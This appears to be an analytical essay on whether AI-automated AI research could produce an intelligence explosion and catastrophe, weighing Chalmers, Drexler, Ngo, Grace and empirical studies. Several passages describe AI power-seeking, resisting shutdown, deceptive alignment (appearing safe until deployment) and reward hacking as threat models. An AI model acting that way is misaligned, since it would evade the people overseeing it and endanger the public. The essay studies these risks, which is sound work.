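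Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it. If the extra code doubled the reviewing time in the example, the first system would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast.

A defender can fairly object that researchers can do other work while experiments run. The project needs 65 days of a person's attention without AI and 27.6 with the first system, so one person could run more than twice as many projects at once. But that would require more than twice the chips, so the objection still depends on how far thinking can replace computing power. A better reply is that AI could also learn to choose questions and review results, which would raise the limit, as in Tadepalli's model.

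### Whether AI can do the remaining steps

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models to suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

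In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

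In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents without a fixed score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

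The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments "bizarre", and the other complained that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

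The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, inadequate tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use its judgements for training. They can't be sure, because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right both times.

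A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a tiny sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and both companies have since released stronger models. The main uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much of the work at leading AI companies resembles these questions. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If that is right, engineering ability might be enough to carry the loop a long way. But 52-fold gains on a task have come with less than a doubling of overall pace, which suggests to me that something other than engineering ability still limits the loop, though that could be chips as easily as judgement.

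### How to test proportionality across generations

None of these measurements compares what different generations can build. Anthropic's training-code task is a useful start, because every model gets the same code and the same checks. A fuller test would also measure the successors:

1. Give a model a standard recipe for training a language model, a fixed number of chips and three months. Its score is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.
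2. Use the improved recipe to train a successor on a fixed amount of computation.
3. Give the successor the original recipe and the same budget, and score it in the same way.
4. Repeat all this with a more capable starting model.

Suppose model A scores 2, meaning it halves the computation, and its successor scores 3. Model B scores 4, twice A's score, so strict tracking requires B's successor to score at least 6. If it scores 5, both models have still built successors better than themselves, but proportionality has failed.

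Researchers would have to choose the scale in advance, because a model that achieves nothing scores 1 on the original scale instead of 0. If they counted halvings, A would score 1, its successor about 1.6 and B 2. B's successor would then need about 3.2 halvings, which is a ninefold reduction, so a sevenfold reduction would fail even though it would pass on the original scale. Researchers would also have to repeat each step several times, because G′ is the best a system can build and a single attempt may fall short of that by chance.

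Such a test would be expensive with large models, and results from small ones might not hold at full scale. Researchers could run a cheaper version with the Darwin Gödel Machine by taking agents with different scores from its archive, letting each produce the same number of offspring, and comparing each agent's best offspring. This would test proportionality for the program surrounding the language model, but not for the model itself.

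A company could also adapt METR's trial by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with equal access to chips, and comparing how much each group improves training over several months. This would provide the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues' calculation lacks. It would be hard to persuade half of the researchers to use the older model, since some of METR's programmers refused to work without AI.

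## Whether an explosion in AI design ability would be enough for catastrophe

Suppose that such a test came out in Chalmers's favour, and that AI systems twice as good at designing AI systems do build successors at least twice as good. That alone would endanger nobody, because the machines might design nothing but better weather forecasters. For the explosion to end in catastrophe, meaning devastating harm across the world or human extinction, four more things have to be true:

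1. The abilities that rise with G include some that confer power, such as breaking into computers, persuading people or planning a long campaign against opponents.
2. Some system has these abilities and uses them, for its own ends or for somebody else's.
3. Its goals, or those of its users, are harmful.
4. People, institutions and other AI systems fail to stop it.

The first condition is the correlation premise for a dangerous H. The others go beyond the restated argument, which ends once G and H are far above human levels. When Chalmers turns to the consequences, he expects disaster if a powerful AI+ has the wrong values, even if they aren't hostile. For example, if it values scientific progress but is indifferent to human existence, he doesn't expect people to survive in the long run.

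Two people can therefore accept the explosion and still disagree widely about the danger. If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 6 per cent. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that an AI catastrophe is more than 10 per cent likely by 2070, and cite Thorstad among those who question whether the risk is that large.

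### Building an ability instead of having it

A brilliant designer of neural networks might be a poor negotiator. Chalmers allows for this possibility by letting G correlate with H′, the capacity to create systems that have H. This is plausible because designers often build things that outperform them, and DeepMind's researchers, for example, didn't need to be chess champions to build AlphaZero.

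Replacing H with H′, the ability to build systems with H, makes the correlation premise easier to satisfy. If H rises along the chain of machines, H′ rises too, because each machine has built a successor with more H. But H′ can also rise when H doesn't, as when a designer that can't persuade anyone learns to build systems that can. The change helps less when progress is limited by a lack of data. Even a skilled designer still has to test its new system on people to find out whether it persuades them.

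With H′, though, a laboratory gets a persuasive system only if somebody decides to build one. Plenty of people might, since advertisers will pay for persuasion and armies will pay for skill at attacking computers. A developer could also build one without much thought, by asking for a system that raises as much money as possible. If 20 groups each had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a dangerous system, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

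An AI system might make the choice itself. The usual reason to expect this is the instrumental convergence thesis, the thesis that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, improving oneself and avoiding shutdown, help with a wide variety of final goals. In an example from Bales and colleagues, a system whose goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants, so it might build a persuasive successor to raise the money.

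This route requires the machine to seek power before it has the abilities that would give it power, so people have some chance of noticing while it is still weak. Bales and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI may see improvement as a risk because it may be unable to control the goals of an improved successor. That seems a real obstacle for early systems, but less of one for a superb designer, since giving a system the goals one wants is arguably part of designing it well.

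If the danger depends on what designers choose to build, developers can try to limit those choices. Chalmers suggests making the first AI+ systems strongly averse to creating further systems, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits it is far from foolproof. He also thinks commercial and military competition may lead developers to ignore such limits.

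### Power without general intelligence

Bales and colleagues break the case for dangerous power-seeking into four questions: why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would build and deploy them. The usual answer to the second question is general intelligence. But they argue that a system only has to be highly capable at various tasks that are useful for gaining power, which they call "supercapability". It doesn't need general intelligence, consciousness, or humanlike beliefs and desires.

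The argument for an explosion can also be stated without the word "intelligence", following Chalmers. If the ability to design and train deep-learning systems amplifies itself, and the ability to do scientific research correlates with it, there is a case for expecting both to explode.

This seems right, since a system that could break into any computer and persuade anyone would be dangerous even if it couldn't write good poetry. But a single ability is rarely enough, so the defender has to show that one system would have several. Loose tracking would ensure this. If a G of 50 guarantees enough skill at persuasion and a G of 80 guarantees enough skill at hacking, then a G of 80 guarantees both. H′ doesn't ensure it, because a designer could put each ability into a different system, and someone or something would then have to combine them.

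Two other routes to power in Bales and colleagues' account depend less on the correlation premise. One is numbers, because software is easy to copy and many cooperating systems could have great power between them. An explosion in software efficiency would directly increase the number of copies. If efficiency rises 1,000-fold, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many, even if no copy gets better at anything. Each copy must already be fairly capable, though, since a million chess programs are no more dangerous than one. The other route is that people hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones. An army might do that with a system that flies drones reliably but has no talent for strategy.

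### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could automate AI research and that progress could then accelerate, but he denies that this requires a powerful agent that improves itself. He argues that separate AI systems, each with a limited job, could perform the many tasks of research and development as services. They would mostly produce more services, such as translation or engineering design. Agents would be one of the possible products, and people could choose whether to order them.

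One of the services would develop new services. Rohin Shah explains in a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, that this makes the collection as a whole generally intelligent. When no existing service can do a task, this service trains a new system or combines existing ones. In Chalmers's terms, the collection has a rising G and a very high H′, but no system in it needs to combine broad abilities with a long-term goal. The explosion can therefore happen without the second condition for catastrophe being met.

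Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis against instrumental convergence. If nearly any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, then highly intelligent systems can have limited goals, and not all goals give a system reason to seek power. A system whose only goal is to translate one page in the next minute has little use for money or allies.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system exists, but he doubts that this arrangement would last. Many tasks are hard to divide between services. For example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing his comments, and he can't see how a service for understanding ideas would share that impression with a service for writing essays. Different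 tasks also use many of the same faculties, so it may be more efficient to build one system that does them all and learns new ones quickly.

Ngo's most important reply concerns how to combine the services. An overseer that can assign services to any task needs a broad understanding of the world and has to carry out long plans. If the overseer is pursuing a goal, it can use every other service to achieve that goal. Drexler could answer, as Ngo expects, that the overseer would itself consist of limited services. Ngo says the disagreement would then be about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

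He also expects companies to remove people from the process. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, and it may end up with a system told to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

AI in 2026 fits neither picture completely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes code, answers science questions and gives health advice, so one model does work that might have been split among dozens of services. This is roughly what one would expect from Ngo's point about shared faculties. But people mostly give such models limited tasks, and OpenAI reports that very little of what its research agents wrote was high-level planning. These limits come as much from how people use the models as from how the models were built, and a user can remove them by giving the model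 a more open-ended task.

Drexler's picture weakens the claim that an explosion in design ability must produce a dangerous agent. It does much less to reduce concern about users with harmful goals, and Drexler himself says that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. Chalmers similarly thinks that building AI that carries out tasks but has no goals of its own might be a useful first step, but that this approach is likely to be unstable because people will eventually build autonomous systems.

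### Whether ability would become power

A system with harmful goals and remarkable abilities might still fail to achieve those goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people owe their power less to individual intelligence than to what they share. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American can have drinks delivered from across the world. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat more capable than any one person to outdo whole societies.

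Grace grants that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. But she says they may also lack property and legal rights, people may not trust them, and their earnings may go to their owners. She adds that they will compete with people using other AI systems, rather than with people working unaided, and those other systems may have much the same abilities and no goals of their own.

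Loose tracking guarantees a high level of H, but overpowering opponents takes more H than the opponents have. If attackers and defenders both become ten times better at computer security, it isn't obvious that either gains. The outcome then depends on how far ahead the leader is, which depends on the speed of the explosion. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the rest and each generation is 10 per cent better than the last. If a generation takes six months, the leader is 10 per cent ahead. If it takes a week, the leader is 26 generations ahead, which is nearly a 12-fold lead in G. The fourth condition is therefore much more likely to hold in a fast explosion, but the restated argument doesn't determine how fast the explosion will be.

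Grace also thinks the usual argument proves too much, since one could make it about corporations. They pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, and don't have quite the same interests as humanity. Yet people can mostly keep the problems they cause under control. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along with a terrible plan. That is a good reply, but it makes the danger depend on AI systems lacking this restraint. Replacing the staff with AI, as Ngo expects companies to do, would remove the restraint from corporations too.

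Opponents must also notice the threat in time. Bales and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development but becomes dangerous once deployed. If that happened, the people best placed to stop the system would have no reason to try until it was already in use.

### Cyber operations, persuasion and laboratory biology

How easily H rises with design ability depends on which H one has in mind. Three abilities that could confer power differ in how much they share with programming and in what a designer needs in order to test a new version:

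| Ability | Overlap with programming | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Large, since much of the work is reading and writing code | A simulated computer network |
| Persuasion | Small | Conversations with many people |
| Laboratory biology | Small, apart from planning and analysing data | Equipment, materials, practised hands and time |

Cyber operations are the best case for the correlation premise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the models have rapidly improved at cyber tasks.

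Models have also become much better at coding, so if programming is G, then G and this H have risen together. That doesn't prove one caused the other, since developers may also have trained their models on security problems. Tests of ability don't show whether the second condition holds, because a model that can carry out an attack might never attempt one unless a person asks it to.

Persuasion shares much less with programming, but AI systems can already change people's minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This shows that a system can have some of this H, but not that the H came from G.

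In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both helped more than making the models larger or tailoring messages to individuals. This is what we would expect if design ability tracks H′, because an ability would then rise most when developers aim for it. Persuasion may also have a ceiling, since weakening someone's belief in a conspiracy theory is much easier than getting a government to give up control of its army.

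Laboratory biology is the hardest of the three to reach from programming. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and others with language models from mid-2025 as well. The main outcome was completing the core set of tasks, which 5.2 per cent did with the models and 6.6 per cent without, or about four people and five. The difference was not significant. With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit, and later models may help more.

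The trial measured how well people did with AI's help, not what an AI system could do with its own laboratory, but it illustrates why high scores on written questions needn't carry over to practical work. Moving from H to H′ doesn't remove this obstacle, because a laboratory robot's designer also needs experiments to find out whether it works, and cells don't grow faster when the designer is more capable. An explosion in design ability could therefore make AI formidable at cyber operations some time before it became formidable in biology.

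### Whether the repair answers the equivocation objection

Müller and Cannon objected that "intelligence" means one thing in the claim about the singularity and another in the orthogonality thesis. With named capacities, one can state both premises without the word. Let G be AI design ability and let H be skill at hacking, persuasion and planning:

1. G will explode, and systems with H far above the human level will follow.
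2. Any level of H can go with almost any goal.
3. So there will be systems with H far above the human level, and nothing about H itself rules out their having harmful goals.

H now means the same thing throughout. But the second premise has changed from Bostrom's thesis about intelligence to a claim about particular abilities, and its defender has to argue for it separately for each ability.

It is easy to show that great skill at hacking or persuasion can serve harmful goals, because criminals and demagogues already have both. This is harder to show for planning. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A machine that could take over the world would need the general's kind of ability, so Müller and Cannon expect it to question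 its goals as well.

But a general can ask whether a battle helps to win the war without asking whether the war is right. Bales and colleagues similarly reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever going through the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. This supports the second premise up to the human level of planning. It is harder to say whether the premise holds far above that level, since nobody has observed such a planner.

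Relying on a broad correlation between abilities also creates a difficulty for the defender. If design ability brings hacking, persuasion and planning with it, it might bring moral insight too. Chalmers notes that on Immanuel Kant's view, a fully rational being is also fully moral, so an intelligence explosion might produce a "morality explosion". On David Hume's view, a system can have any values, however rational it is. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. In a footnote, he says that designs that separate values from reasoning are certainly possible, at least in limited systems, but may not be an effective route to AI.

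Moving to H′ avoids part of this difficulty by making it easier to believe that dangerous systems are possible. A designer that can build whatever it likes can build a system that plans brilliantly and has no interest in morality, unless planning well and caring about morality are inseparable. But if the designer has moral insight, that may lead it not to build such a system, so H′ leaves open whether anyone will.

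The third condition requires more than the possibility that a system could have unwanted goals. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with the point that safety depends on the goals that future systems develop, which human intentions and training methods will constrain. They describe two ways training can still go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. A system that earned points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. One that learned to collect shields for protection from monsters kept collecting them when there were none. These are small examples, but they support the third condition better than the orthogonality thesis does, because they show how unwanted goals arise and not just that they are possible.

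If the harmful goals belong to the users, a defender of the argument doesn't need an orthogonality premise about machines. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people design or use it badly, though they don't attribute this danger to superintelligence or a singularity. An explosion in design ability would make such systems more capable and easier to obtain.
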